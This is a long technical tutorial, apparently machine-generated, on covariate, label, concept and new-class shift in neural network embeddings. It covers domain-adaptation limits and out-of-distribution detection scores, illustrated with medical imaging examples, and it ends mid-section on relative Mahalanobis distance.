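# Covariate shift in learned representations: telling it from label shift, and using it to detect out-of-distribution inputs

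## The kinds of distribution shift and the parts of a classifier

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. In covariate shift, one form of this, the inputs change but the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. For example, if a hospital trains a neural network to find pneumonia on chest X-rays and later replaces its X-ray machine, the result is covariate shift, or close to it. If a larger share of patients have pneumonia in winter, the result is a different problem called label shift. The network still makes predictions in both cases, and the staff cannot tell from any single prediction which shift has occurred.

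Many methods for detecting such changes work on the network's learned representation, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers that the network computes from each input and uses to make its prediction. Some of these methods compare a batch of recent inputs with the training data. Others check one input at a time and flag it if it appears to be out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it comes from a distribution other than the training distribution. Inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution.

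### Four kinds of shift

Let x stand for an input, such as an X-ray image, and y for its label, such as the diagnosis. Their joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each pairing, and there are two ways to break it into factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

In the factorization p(x)p(y|x), p(x) describes the images that the hospital takes, and p(y|x) is the probability of each diagnosis given the image. In p(y)p(x|y), p(y) is the prevalence of each diagnosis, and p(x|y) describes the images of patients who have it. Both factorizations are correct for any data. The choice between them matters only when the distribution of the data changes, because a change may affect one factor but not the other.

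In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists scanners, acquisition protocols and patient populations as common causes in medicine. For instance, a new scanner may produce grainier images, but an expert would still give the same diagnosis for any given image.

In label shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. More patients have pneumonia in January than in July, but pneumonia looks much the same on an X-ray in either month. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) describes label shift as a change in the mixing proportions of the classes and uses dengue fever as its example.

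Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), so that the same input now has a different right answer. If a medical society lowers the blood pressure at which doctors diagnose hypertension, some patients whose blood pressure hasn't changed will now be diagnosed with it. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, give a less obvious case in which the health centres in an international project follow slightly different grading scales or employ annotators with different levels of experience.

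New-class shift occurs when inputs come from classes that were absent in training, such as patients with a disease that nobody had yet described. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) formally defines these new classes as having probability zero in the training data.

The new scanner in the example is a pure covariate shift only to the extent that p(y|x) stays the same for any given image x. Amos Storkey treats a changed measuring system as a separate category, "domain shift", in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009). He supposes that there is an unchanging quantity x₀, here the patient's anatomy, and that the observer sees only x = f(x₀). A new instrument changes f. If the new scanner renders all tissue brighter, a shade of grey that used to indicate fluid may now indicate healthy lung, in which case p(y|x) has changed along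 with p(x).

Different kinds of shift also occur together. Castro and colleagues imagine a network trained to diagnose prostate cancer from high-resolution 3-tesla MRI scans of mostly younger men, then used in clinics with conventional 1.5-tesla scanners and a different mix of ages. The images differ in quality, and the prostates differ in size and appearance. The researchers warn that domain adaptation, a family of methods that adjust a model to a new source of data, may fail or even do harm if the prevalence of the classes has changed too.

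### Why label shift changes the right prediction

It is easy to assume that if diseases look the same as before, the correct reading of an image is the same as before. Normally it is not. Label shift holds p(x|y) fixed, but a classifier predicts p(y|x), and Bayes' rule connects the two through the prevalence:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

Suppose 9% of sick patients and 1% of healthy patients produce a certain kind of image, so it is nine times as likely under disease as under health. At 10% prevalence, 1,000 patients include 100 sick people, of whom 9 produce the image, and 900 healthy people, of whom 9 also produce it. A patient with this image therefore has a 50% chance of being sick. If prevalence rises to 30%, the 300 sick patients produce 27 such images and the 700 healthy ones produce 7, so the chance rises to 27 in 34, or 79%, even though the image and the way the disease looks have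 not changed. A network trained on data with 10% prevalence will still report about 50%.

Differences in prevalence between real datasets can be much larger than this. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports 27 malignant cases out of 103 at Emory University, 36 out of 78 in the test data from Duke University, and 447 out of 449 in a dataset from the company iCAD. The same nine-to-one image would mean a 76% chance of cancer at Emory, 89% at Duke and more than 99.9% in the iCAD data. (The three groups of patients differed in age as well, so this was not a pure label shift.)

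The calculation also shows that if concept shift means any change in p(y|x), label shift is usually a concept shift too. Under label shift, the whole change in p(y|x) follows from the new prevalence, so we can calculate it with Bayes' rule if we know that prevalence. When a diagnostic criterion changes, adjusting for prevalence can't recover the new p(y|x). It is best to reserve the term "concept shift" for changes of this second kind.

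Covariate shift can make a model's predictions worse even though, by definition, it doesn't change the right prediction for any input. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) point out in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that a model trained on finite data tends to fit well where the training inputs were dense, and may fit badly where the new inputs lie. Storkey illustrates this with a straight line fitted to curved data, which can be adequate over one stretch of the curve and useless over the next, even though the curve stays the same.

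### When both assumptions hold, and how to choose between them

A change of prevalence leaves p(y|x) unchanged when the input determines the label. Suppose that 9% of sick patients produce a certain image and no healthy patient ever does. The chance of disease given that image is then 100% at any prevalence above zero. If every possible image is equally decisive for one class or another, the same change can meet the definitions of both label shift and covariate shift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes this overlap and recommends label shift methods in such cases, since labels are much simpler to work with than images. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) removes the overlap by counting a change as covariate shift only if p(x|y) also changes.

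How often the special case applies depends on the task. A chest X-ray often leaves much more doubt about its label than a clear photograph of a dog does. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) argues that theories that assume one fixed label per input oversimplify, because hidden causes and labelling errors are common in practice. Whether the case applies also depends on what counts as the input. A network may map images with different labels to the same internal features, so a label that is certain given the image can be uncertain given the features.

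Outside the special case, people have to choose which assumption to make, and they usually go by causal direction. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the mechanism by which a cause produces its effect is independent of how often the cause occurs, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. When y causes x, as a disease causes symptoms or the intention to write a 7 causes the image of a 7, the mechanism is p(x|y). A change in the prevalence of y should leave p(x|y) unchanged, which is label shift. When x causes y, the mechanism is p(y|x), and a change in the inputs should leave it unchanged, which is covariate shift. Storkey's example is predicting lung cancer from smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how much people smoke, but not the risk that goes with a given habit.

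For medical images, Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label would have changed if someone had digitally edited the image before it was labeled. A biopsy result would not have changed, so the disease counts as the cause of the image, and label shift is the natural assumption. A dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious", reached by looking at the picture, might have changed, so the image is the cause of the label. The same photographs of skin lesions can therefore belong to either category, depending on how they were labeled. The test does not settle every case, because some labels, such as a radiologist's report, may draw on blood tests as well as the scan.

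The causal argument is a reason to expect one pattern over another, but it can fail. A vaccine may both reduce the number of cases and make the remaining ones milder, which changes both p(y) and p(x|y). Researchers also disagree about how much weight to give the causal direction. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) includes it in its definitions, so that covariate shift can occur only where x causes y. Read strictly, this excludes a blurred photograph of a dog, since the dog caused the photograph. Papers on image recognition generally ignore the condition and call blur a covariate shift, which is reasonable as long as the animal is still identifiable in the blurred picture.

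### The names in the literature

Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term "covariate shift" in 2000 (*Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, 2023). The 2009 book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues popularized "dataset shift" as the name for any difference between the joint distributions in training and in use, with covariate shift as the case where p(y|x) stays fixed. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues surveyed the field's terminology and found it inconsistent. Researchers had called the general phenomenon "concept drift", "changing environments" and "fracture points", among other names. Cieslak and Chawla had defined covariate shift as a change in p(y|x), which the usual definition holds fixed.

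| Name | What changes | What stays the same | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The distribution of inputs | The probability of each label given the input | Population drift, population shift |
| Label shift | The prevalence of the classes | The distribution of inputs within each class | Prior probability shift, target shift, prevalence shift, global drift |
| Concept shift | The right answer for a given input | In the strict definition, the distribution of inputs | Concept drift, annotation shift |
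| New-class shift | The set of classes | Nothing in particular | Semantic shift |

Most of the present confusion concerns new classes. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) defines semantic shift as a change in p(y) large enough that new classes appear, and *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (2023) also describes it as a shift in p(y). Label shift is a change in p(y) too, but under label shift the training data contain examples of every class, whereas they contain none of a new class. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) instead defines "concept/semantic shift" as a change in p(y|x), and gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that is given a fox as input. But the correct labels for cats and dogs do not change in this example. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025)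 groups label shift and concept shift under the heading "semantic shifts".

Papers also use the term "label shift" in different ways. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann et al., 2026) lists mislabelling among the causes of label shift. This is a mistake under the standard definition, because wrong labels change p(y|x) directly and usually change p(x|y) too. When a paper uses any of these terms, it helps to check the formula first, and then whether the test data contain classes that the model never learned.

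### From input to prediction

A neural network that classifies images has two parts. The larger part, the feature extractor, is a function f that turns the input x into a vector z = f(x). This vector is the embedding, or learned representation, and researchers usually take it from the layer just before the output. It is far smaller than the image. In ResNet-18, a common image network, the embedding has 512 numbers, whereas a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000. Training arranges the embeddings so that the classes are easy to separate, so the embeddings may keep or lose traces of a shift, depending on what the training task required.

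The second part is usually a single linear layer. It multiplies the embedding by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector b, which gives one raw score per class. These scores are the logits. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

probability of class k = exp(logit k) / sum of exp(logit j) over all classes j

Suppose a network is trained on three classes, healthy, pneumonia and tuberculosis, and computes the logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 for an X-ray. The softmax exponentiates these to get about 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, then divides each by their sum to get probabilities of about 66%, 24% and 10%. The probabilities of the three classes always add up to 100%, even if the patient has a fourth disease that the network was not trained on. The softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, so adding 5 to each would leave all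 three probabilities unchanged.

### OOD detectors and how to grade them

An OOD detector gives each input a score and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. The score can come from the network's outputs or from its embedding, as Jaziri and colleagues explain. A simple output-based score is 100% minus the largest softmax probability, which gives 34% for the X-ray above. One possible embedding-based score is the distance from z to the nearest training embeddings. Papers differ on whether a covariate-shifted input should count as OOD. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues treat it as in-distribution if it belongs to a known class, while in some of the work that *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) surveys, the detector should reject it.

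Two measures of detector quality appear in almost every paper. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the detector ranks a random OOD input as more unusual than a random in-distribution one. A perfect detector reaches 100%, and guessing gives 50%. FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as normal when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. Lower is better. (The "positives" in this convention are the inputs accepted as normal, so a false positive is an OOD input that slips through.)

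A detector can have a fairly high AUROC and still miss half of the inputs it should catch, which FPR@95 would show. Suppose a detector gives 20 ordinary X-rays the scores 1 to 20, where a higher score means more unusual, and gives four X-rays of an unknown disease the scores 10.5, 18.5, 25 and 30. The first of the four outranks 10 ordinary images, the second outranks 18, and the other two outrank all 20. The unknown-disease image therefore ranks higher in 68 of the 80 possible pairs, for an AUROC of 85%. To accept 95% of the ordinary images, or 19 of the 20, the threshold must lie between 19 and 20. Two of the four unknown-disease images score below it, so FPR@95 is 50%.

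Neither measure depends on how rare OOD inputs are. If this detector screened 10,000 X-rays, 10 of which showed the unknown disease, it would flag about 5 of those 10 and about 500 ordinary images.

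## What each kind of shift does to the embeddings

A trained network tends to send inputs of the same class to nearby embeddings, so the embeddings of a dataset usually form clusters, roughly one per class. The distribution of all the embeddings is a weighted mixture of the clusters:

p(z) = sum over all classes y of p(y) p(z|y)

Here p(z|y) gives the location and shape of class y's cluster, and p(y) is the cluster's weight. The formula holds for any network and any data. Someone who monitors a deployed network without labels sees only p(z), which can change because the class weights change, the clusters change, or both.

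### Label shift changes only the weights

Label shift changes p(y) and leaves p(x|y) alone. The network is a fixed function, so the chance that a member of class y lands on a particular embedding is the total probability of the class-y inputs that the network sends there:

p(z|y) = sum of p(x|y) over all inputs x with f(x) = z

Label shift leaves p(x|y) unchanged, so p(z|y) doesn't change either, because the embedding z is a fixed function of the input x. If pneumonia becomes three times as common, its cluster gets three times the weight but keeps its place and shape. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, prove this for a network's predicted classes, and the same argument covers any fixed function of the input, however much information it discards. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, notes that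 label shift remains label shift even if we drop some of the features or reduce them to a handful of values.

Label shift still moves the average embedding. Suppose that along one coordinate the healthy cluster is centred at 0 and the pneumonia cluster at 10. If prevalence rises from 10% to 30%, the average rises from 1 to 3, even though the network gives every image the same embedding as before. The average would also rise from 1 to 3 if prevalence stayed at 10% and a new scanner added 2 to every embedding along that coordinate.

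Some label shifts don't change the distribution of embeddings, p(z). For example, if pneumonia and tuberculosis have the same distribution of embeddings, one disease can replace the other without changing p(z). To rule this out, Lipton and colleagues require the network's average outputs for the different classes to be linearly independent, meaning that no class's average output is a weighted combination of the others'.

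The result also doesn't hold in reverse, because embeddings can show a pure label shift when the inputs have changed in other ways too. Suppose a hospital buys a scanner that produces grainier images just as pneumonia becomes more common, and the network ignores grain. The new scanner changes the images within each class but not their embeddings. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls this situation generalized label shift. As *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) explains, some methods look for a mapping that produces it, since label shift is easier to handle than most other changes.

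### How a covariate shift can become a concept shift

Covariate shift keeps p(y|x) fixed, but the last layer of the network works from z, so what matters to it is p(y|z). Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, write out how the two are related:

p(y|z) = [sum of p(y|x) p(x) over all x with f(x) = z] / [sum of p(x) over the same inputs]

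The distribution p(y|z) is an average of p(y|x) over all the inputs that share the embedding z, weighted by how common each input is. A covariate shift changes how common the inputs are, so it can change the average.

Suppose a network gives the same embedding to two kinds of lung shadow, a and b. Pneumonia is present in 90% of patients with shadow a and 20% of patients with shadow b. In the training data, 80% of the images with this embedding show a and 20% show b, so the probability of pneumonia given the embedding is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. The hospital then starts to serve a different population, and now 20% of these images show a and 80% show b. The probability falls to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34.

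If the two shadows together are as common as before, p(z) has not changed. The network still outputs a 76% probability of pneumonia for these patients, which used to be correct, but now only 34% of them have it. No test on the embeddings can detect this change, because the network gives a and b the same embedding. Comparing the images themselves could detect it, and so could comparing activations at an earlier layer that still separates the two shadows.

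Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, offer a way to put numbers on this. Mix the old and new data, pick an example at random, and ask how many bits of information it gives about which dataset it came from. The total for an input and its label splits into two parts:

total shift = I(x; t) + I(y; t|x)

Here t records which dataset the example came from. I(x; t) is the information in the input alone, which measures covariate shift, and I(y; t|x) is what the label adds, which measures concept shift. If we mix equal numbers of old and new images of the two shadows, the inputs carry 0.28 bits of covariate shift and no concept shift. The embeddings carry no covariate shift and 0.13 bits of concept shift. (The other 0.15 bits are lost.)

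The problem also arises when inputs share an embedding by design. Tasche gives an example with a single measurement that follows a bell curve in each class, with a mean of 0 in the negative class and 1.5 in the positive class, and a standard deviation of 1 in both. In training, 30% of cases are positive. The new measurements are higher, with a mean of 2.5, but the probability of a positive label given the exact measurement stays the same. About three in four of the new cases are positive. If we keep only whether the measurement is above 0.75, and assume that the share of positives on each side of the cutoff has not changed, we estimate about 56%. This is too low because the cutoff groups moderately high and very high measurements together, and the new data contain more of the very high ones. Tasche finds that moving the cutoff doesn't solve the problem.

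### When covariate shift survives, and how to check

If the network never gives two different inputs the same embedding, p(y|z) equals p(y|x) for the single input x that produces z, so it cannot change under covariate shift. Johansson and colleagues state that only such an invertible map guarantees this for all distributions. This condition would be hard to meet because classifiers compress their inputs heavily.

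Tasche proves that a weaker condition is enough, provided that the new data contain only kinds of input that could also have occurred in training. The embedding must be sufficient, which Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, define as y being independent of x once z is known. This means the embedding keeps everything in the input that bears on the label. If both lung shadows had meant a 90% chance of pneumonia, merging them would have done no harm, because the chance would still be 90% for any mix of the two. Tasche also shows that the condition is necessary. If an embedding is not sufficient, some covariate shift will change p(y|z), although a particular shift may not.

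A network that outputs the exact p(y|x) for every input must have a sufficient embedding, because it computes that probability from z alone. Real networks only approximate p(y|x), and training does little to preserve distinctions that rarely matter in the training data.

A test for sufficiency compares two models on labelled examples that neither has seen. One predicts the label from z alone, and the other from z plus the original input or facts such as the scanner model and the patient's age. If the second model predicts better, the embedding has lost information relevant to the label. For the two lung shadows, knowing which one the image shows would reduce the average log loss from 0.80 to 0.52 bits.

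A negative result is less informative, because the second model may be too weak to find what the embedding lost, and the test can easily miss distinctions that were rare in training. If shadow b had made up only 1% of the training images with this embedding, telling it apart from shadow a would have reduced the loss by only about 0.02 bits. But the probability of pneumonia given this embedding would fall from 89% to 34% if the mix later became 20% a and 80% b.

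If the labelled data come from several hospitals, we can also check whether images with similar embeddings have the same proportion of positive labels at each one. Federici and colleagues prove that if the old and new data differ only in which hospitals they come from, the concept shift in the embeddings is at most the information that the hospital adds about the label once the embedding z is known. But we can only measure this information on hospitals we have labels for, and a new hospital may differ from all of them.

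### Clusters that move, stretch or appear

Many covariate shifts do leave visible traces in the embeddings. *NEO* (2025) compares the embeddings of clean images with those of the same images after corruption. The method separates the movement of each class's cluster into two parts, where μ is an average embedding of clean images and μ̃ is the corresponding average for corrupted ones:

global shift = μ̃(all images) − μ(all images)

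class shift = μ̃(class c) − μ(class c) − global shift

The movement is partly shared across classes. For every type of corruption, 80% of the images changed most in one of the same 50 or fewer dimensions. Recentring the corrupted embeddings made their directions and lengths more similar to those of the clean ones. However, the overall average also moves under label shift, so recentring after a change in prevalence would displace clusters that had not moved.

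The effect of a displacement on the predictions depends on its direction. If every embedding moves by a vector d, the logits of every input change by Wd, where W is the last layer's weight matrix. If Wd has the same value for every class, the softmax output stays the same, so a displacement can be clearly visible in the embeddings without changing any prediction. Other displacements push every input toward the same class.

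If clusters move toward each other, the change can resemble label shift. *Learning to Test* (2026) gives a bound for two classes. If the clusters start a distance D apart and one drifts by a distance δ, the apparent share of a class changes by at most δ/D. With a drift of 0.5 and a separation of 10, a prevalence estimate could be off by up to 5 percentage points. Networks that separate the classes more widely therefore tolerate more drift.

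Clusters can also change in size. If a blurred image activates the same features as a sharp one but only half as strongly, its embedding lies halfway between the sharp image's embedding and the origin. Blurring an X-ray with logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 would then change them to 1.0, 0.5 and 0.05 (if the added vector b is zero), and the probability of its top class would fall from 66% to 50%. The network would make the same prediction but be less confident. If the embeddings of a class spread out in all directions, its cluster may begin to overlap with others, and the network will make more mistakes even though the cluster's centre has not moved.

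A new class adds another term to the mixture. If a share s of the new inputs belongs to it and the known classes are otherwise unchanged, then:

p_new(z) = (1 − s) p(z) + s p(z|new class)

A new class that lands in an empty region forms its own cluster, which is easy to find once there are enough examples. But it may land on a known cluster instead, because the network learned only the features it needed to separate its training classes. Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have pneumonia, and then 50 more arrive with an unknown disease that the network embeds exactly like pneumonia. In the embeddings, the prevalence of pneumonia seems to have risen from 10% to 14%.

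### Concept shift is invisible without labels

If the right answers change but the distribution of inputs, p(x), does not, the distribution of anything computed from x also stays the same, including the embeddings, the logits, the softmax probabilities and the score of any detector. For example, patients' measurements contain no sign that a medical society has changed its definition of hypertension.

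Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, explain that if the features have the same distribution as before, any accuracy estimate based on them should show no change. The labels may still have changed in any way, so the estimate can be arbitrarily wrong. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) tests a monitoring system that tracked quantities such as the model's scores and its uncertainty. Under pure concept shift, every one of them changed by exactly zero in every time window. No other result was possible, so the test mainly checked the mathematics.

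*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) points out that a detector using only unlabelled data can still raise an alarm when concept shift occurs together with a change in p(x). But the detector is responding to the change in p(x), and it would raise the same alarm if the correct label for each input had not changed.

A visible change in p(z) can also be ambiguous. In the earlier example of an image nine times as likely under disease as under health, the rise in prevalence increased the number of such images per 1,000 patients from 18 to 34 and made each one a stronger sign of disease. A covariate shift could produce the same increase, but the chance of disease given the image would stay at 50%. The unlabelled data would be identical in the two cases, so we need either labels or an assumption about the kind of shift to choose between them.

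### Training the network to produce matching embeddings

If a change in p(z) is a sign of trouble, one response is to train the network so that p(z) is the same for the old and the new data. Many domain adaptation methods do this. A well-known example is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which trains a second network to predict from an embedding which dataset the input came from. It trains the feature extractor to make this prediction impossible while keeping the error on the labelled training data low.

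The usual justification is an upper bound on the error:

error on new data ≤ error on training data + distance between the two distributions + λ

λ is the lowest total error that any single classifier of the chosen type can reach on the two datasets. Training reduces the first two terms, but λ depends on the new labels, which nobody has, and matching the embeddings can increase λ.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an extreme version of the lung-shadow problem, in which the attempt fails completely. The training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and are labelled 1 above −1/2 and 0 below. The new inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and are labelled 1 below 3/2 and 0 above. A classifier that answers 1 between −1/2 and 3/2, and 0 elsewhere, makes no mistakes on either dataset. But suppose the feature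 extractor adds 1 to the training inputs and subtracts 1 from the new ones. Both sets of embeddings are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, but every embedding has opposite labels in the two datasets, so the two error rates of any classifier that uses these embeddings add up to 100%.

Unlabelled data can't show whether a network whose embeddings match across the training and new data will classify the new data correctly. In an example by Johansson and colleagues, the inputs are points in a square, and the label depends only on whether a point is in the upper half. All training points are in the upper left or lower right quarter, and all new points are in the other two quarters. A network that keeps only the vertical coordinate will classify every point correctly. One that keeps only the horizontal coordinate will match the embeddings just as well and be perfect on the training data, but it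 will be wrong about every new point.

Differences in prevalence cause a more general difficulty. If the embeddings match exactly, a classifier must give each answer equally often on both datasets. Suppose that 10% of the training cases and 50% of the new cases are positive. A classifier that calls 10% of cases positive must be wrong about at least 40% of the new ones, and for any other proportion, the two error rates still add up to at least 40%. Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound that also covers imperfect matches:

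error on training data + error on new data ≥ ½ (d(labels) − d(embeddings))²

Here d is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how different two distributions are on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound applies when the labels differ by at least as much as the embeddings. In this example, if the embeddings match perfectly, the bound guarantees only that the total error is at least about 7%, so it is much looser than the simple count. But it shows that when prevalence differs, error can be low on both datasets only if the embeddings differ too.

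Experiments with images of digits show both the benefit and the harm of matching embeddings. Johansson and colleagues cite earlier results for networks trained on plain handwritten digits and tested on digits laid over random photographs. Accuracy was above 55% with training on the plain digits alone, above 80% after adaptation with unlabelled new images, and above 95% with training on labelled new images. The background was irrelevant to the label, and matching the embeddings helped the network ignore it. The researchers then removed some of the digits from the new data. DANN's advantage over ordinary training shrank as they removed more, and eventually disappeared. When the new images were also plain digits, so that no adaptation was needed, DANN got steadily worse as they removed digits. Its embeddings still contained most of the necessary information, since refitting only the last layer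 with the new labels worked almost as well as training a whole network on them.

Zhao and colleagues ran DANN on pairs of digit datasets with different class proportions. Accuracy on the new data peaked in fewer than 10 iterations, then slowly declined while accuracy on the training data kept improving, so training accuracy alone could not have shown when to stop.

Keeping a conditional distribution the same across environments can work better than matching p(z), but the right choice of distribution depends on how the data were generated. Federici and colleagues tested this on coloured digits whose colour was a misleading clue to the label. When the frequency of each digit varied between environments, keeping p(y|z) the same helped, while keeping p(z|y) the same failed. Keeping p(z|y) the same was the only approach that worked when the frequency of each label varied instead. The practical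 training methods often fell well short of what these conditions could achieve in theory.

Matching embeddings therefore don't show that a monitored model's predictions are reliable. For example, a network that maps every input to the same vector has perfectly matching embeddings, but it is useless because it can't distinguish one input from another.

### What covariate shift cannot guarantee

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) show in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no algorithm can avoid these failures in general, even when p(y|x) is fixed. They consider three assumptions: that p(y|x) is the same in both datasets (covariate shift), that the two input distributions are close, and that some simple classifier does well on both datasets. The last two together are enough for successful learning, but covariate shift with only one of the others is not. For either such pair,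 any algorithm, and any number of training examples and unlabelled new inputs, there is a case that meets both assumptions but gives the algorithm at least a 50% chance of being wrong on at least half of the new data.

In a simple example, the inputs are twelve evenly spaced points on a line, numbered 0 to 11. The training data are the odd-numbered points, all labeled 0, and the new data are the even-numbered points, all labeled 1. No point is in both datasets, so p(y|x) doesn't change for any point, and this is covariate shift. The two datasets are also close together, since any stretch of the line contains about as many points from one as from the other. But a classifier that learns from the training data to answer 0 everywhere will be wrong about every new point.

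The researchers argue that the outcome does not depend on the two datasets having no inputs in common. Giving each missing point a tiny probability in the other dataset would not change it, because a training set of ordinary size would almost never include one of these points. More overlap helps, but learning can still require a great deal of data. Ben-David and Urner find in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also find that most of these examples can be unlabelled, so unlabelled data from the new distribution are provably useful.

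These are all worst-case results, so they rule out a guarantee that adaptation will work but are compatible with its success on digits over photographs. The same reasoning applies to embeddings, with z in place of x. Even if p(y|z) is the same wherever old and new embeddings overlap, we can infer little from this about new embeddings in regions where the training data had none. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* shows that a change in p(y|x) isn't well defined for inputs that occur in only one of the datasets. The entries for p(y|z) in the table below therefore apply only where the old and new embeddings overlap.

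| Shift in the inputs | p(z) | p(z\|y) | p(y\|z) | What unlabelled embeddings can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | Changes, if the classes have distinct clusters | Same | Usually changes | The new class weights, if we assume label shift |
| Covariate shift, sufficient embedding | Changes, unless the shift affects only what the network ignores | Usually changes if p(z) does | Same | The change in p(z) |
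| Covariate shift, embedding not sufficient | May or may not change | Usually changes | Can change | The change in p(z), if any, but not the change in p(y\|z) |
| Concept shift with p(x) fixed | Same | Usually changes | Usually changes | Nothing |
| New class in an empty region | Gains a cluster | Same for known classes | Same for known clusters | That unfamiliar embeddings have appeared |
| New class on a known cluster | That cluster gains weight | Same for known classes | Changes in that cluster | A change that looks like label shift |

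## Scoring a single input from its embedding or its logits

An OOD detector can score an input using its logits, its embedding or both. Researchers introduced the main scores between 2016 and 2022, and work in 2025 and 2026 has mostly refined them. All of these scores work with an already trained network. In the formulas below, a higher score means a more unusual input, although some papers use the opposite sign.

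### Scores from the logits

The simplest score measures how unsure the network is of its top class:

score = 1 − largest softmax probability

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the maximum softmax probability to detect both misclassified and OOD inputs. They warn that this probability can be misleading on its own. A network trained on handwritten digits gave random noise an average top-class probability of 91%. The probability still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%, because the network was usually even more confident about real digits.

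The softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, propose a score that keeps it:

energy = −T log [sum of exp(logit k / T) over all classes k]

T is a constant called the temperature, usually set to 1. The X-ray with logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 has an energy of about −2.4. Adding 5 to each logit would lower the energy to −7.4.

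Liu and colleagues give an example from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The top softmax probability barely separated a CIFAR-10 image (1.0) from a photograph of a house number (0.99), but their energies were further apart, at −11.19 and −7.11.

The argument that energy reflects how common an input is relies on the fact that training raises the logit of the correct class on the training data. This connection is loose because the training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, which don't fix the overall level of the logits. Only experiments can show whether that level is informative for a given network.

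### Scores from the embedding

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far an embedding lies from the nearest class. They compute the mean embedding μ_k of each class k, and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which describes how widely embeddings spread around their class means in each direction. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean:

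d_k(z) = (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

score = smallest d_k(z) over all classes k

This is an ordinary squared distance, but with each direction measured in units of its standard deviation. Moving 2 units along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.5 adds 16 to the squared distance, while moving 2 units along one with a standard deviation of 4 adds only 0.25. The original method combined distances from several layers, but most later work uses only the embedding.

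If the embeddings of each class are Gaussian and all classes share the same covariance, Bayes' rule gives class probabilities with exactly the form of a linear layer followed by a softmax. Lee and colleagues take this as a reason to think that the embeddings of a softmax classifier might be Gaussian. But other distributions can lead to the same probabilities, so a softmax classifier's embeddings don't have to be Gaussian.

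Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested the embeddings of each class and found that they were not Gaussian. Their own score makes no assumption about the shape of the clusters. It divides every embedding by its length ‖z‖, then looks for similar training examples:

u = z / ‖z‖

score = distance from u to the k-th nearest normalized training embedding

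The researchers set k, the number of neighbours, to 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The detector has to store all the training embeddings, but search software can find the neighbours in milliseconds.

This score can make typical inputs from rare classes look out-of-distribution. If the training data include 30 images of a rare disease and k is 50, at least 20 of the 50 nearest neighbours of even a typical case must come from other classes. If the disease forms a separate cluster, the distance to the 50th neighbour will be large.

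Mahalanobis distance has a different weakness, which is that it adds up all directions, including those that don't help to tell the classes apart. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, studied a network trained on CIFAR-100 and given images from CIFAR-10, whose classes were new to it. The new images stood out in the 120 directions of greatest variance. In the remaining directions they looked like familiar images, but these directions contributed so much to the total distance that they obscured the difference. The researchers therefore subtract a second distance:

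relative d_k(z) = d_k(z) − d_0(z)

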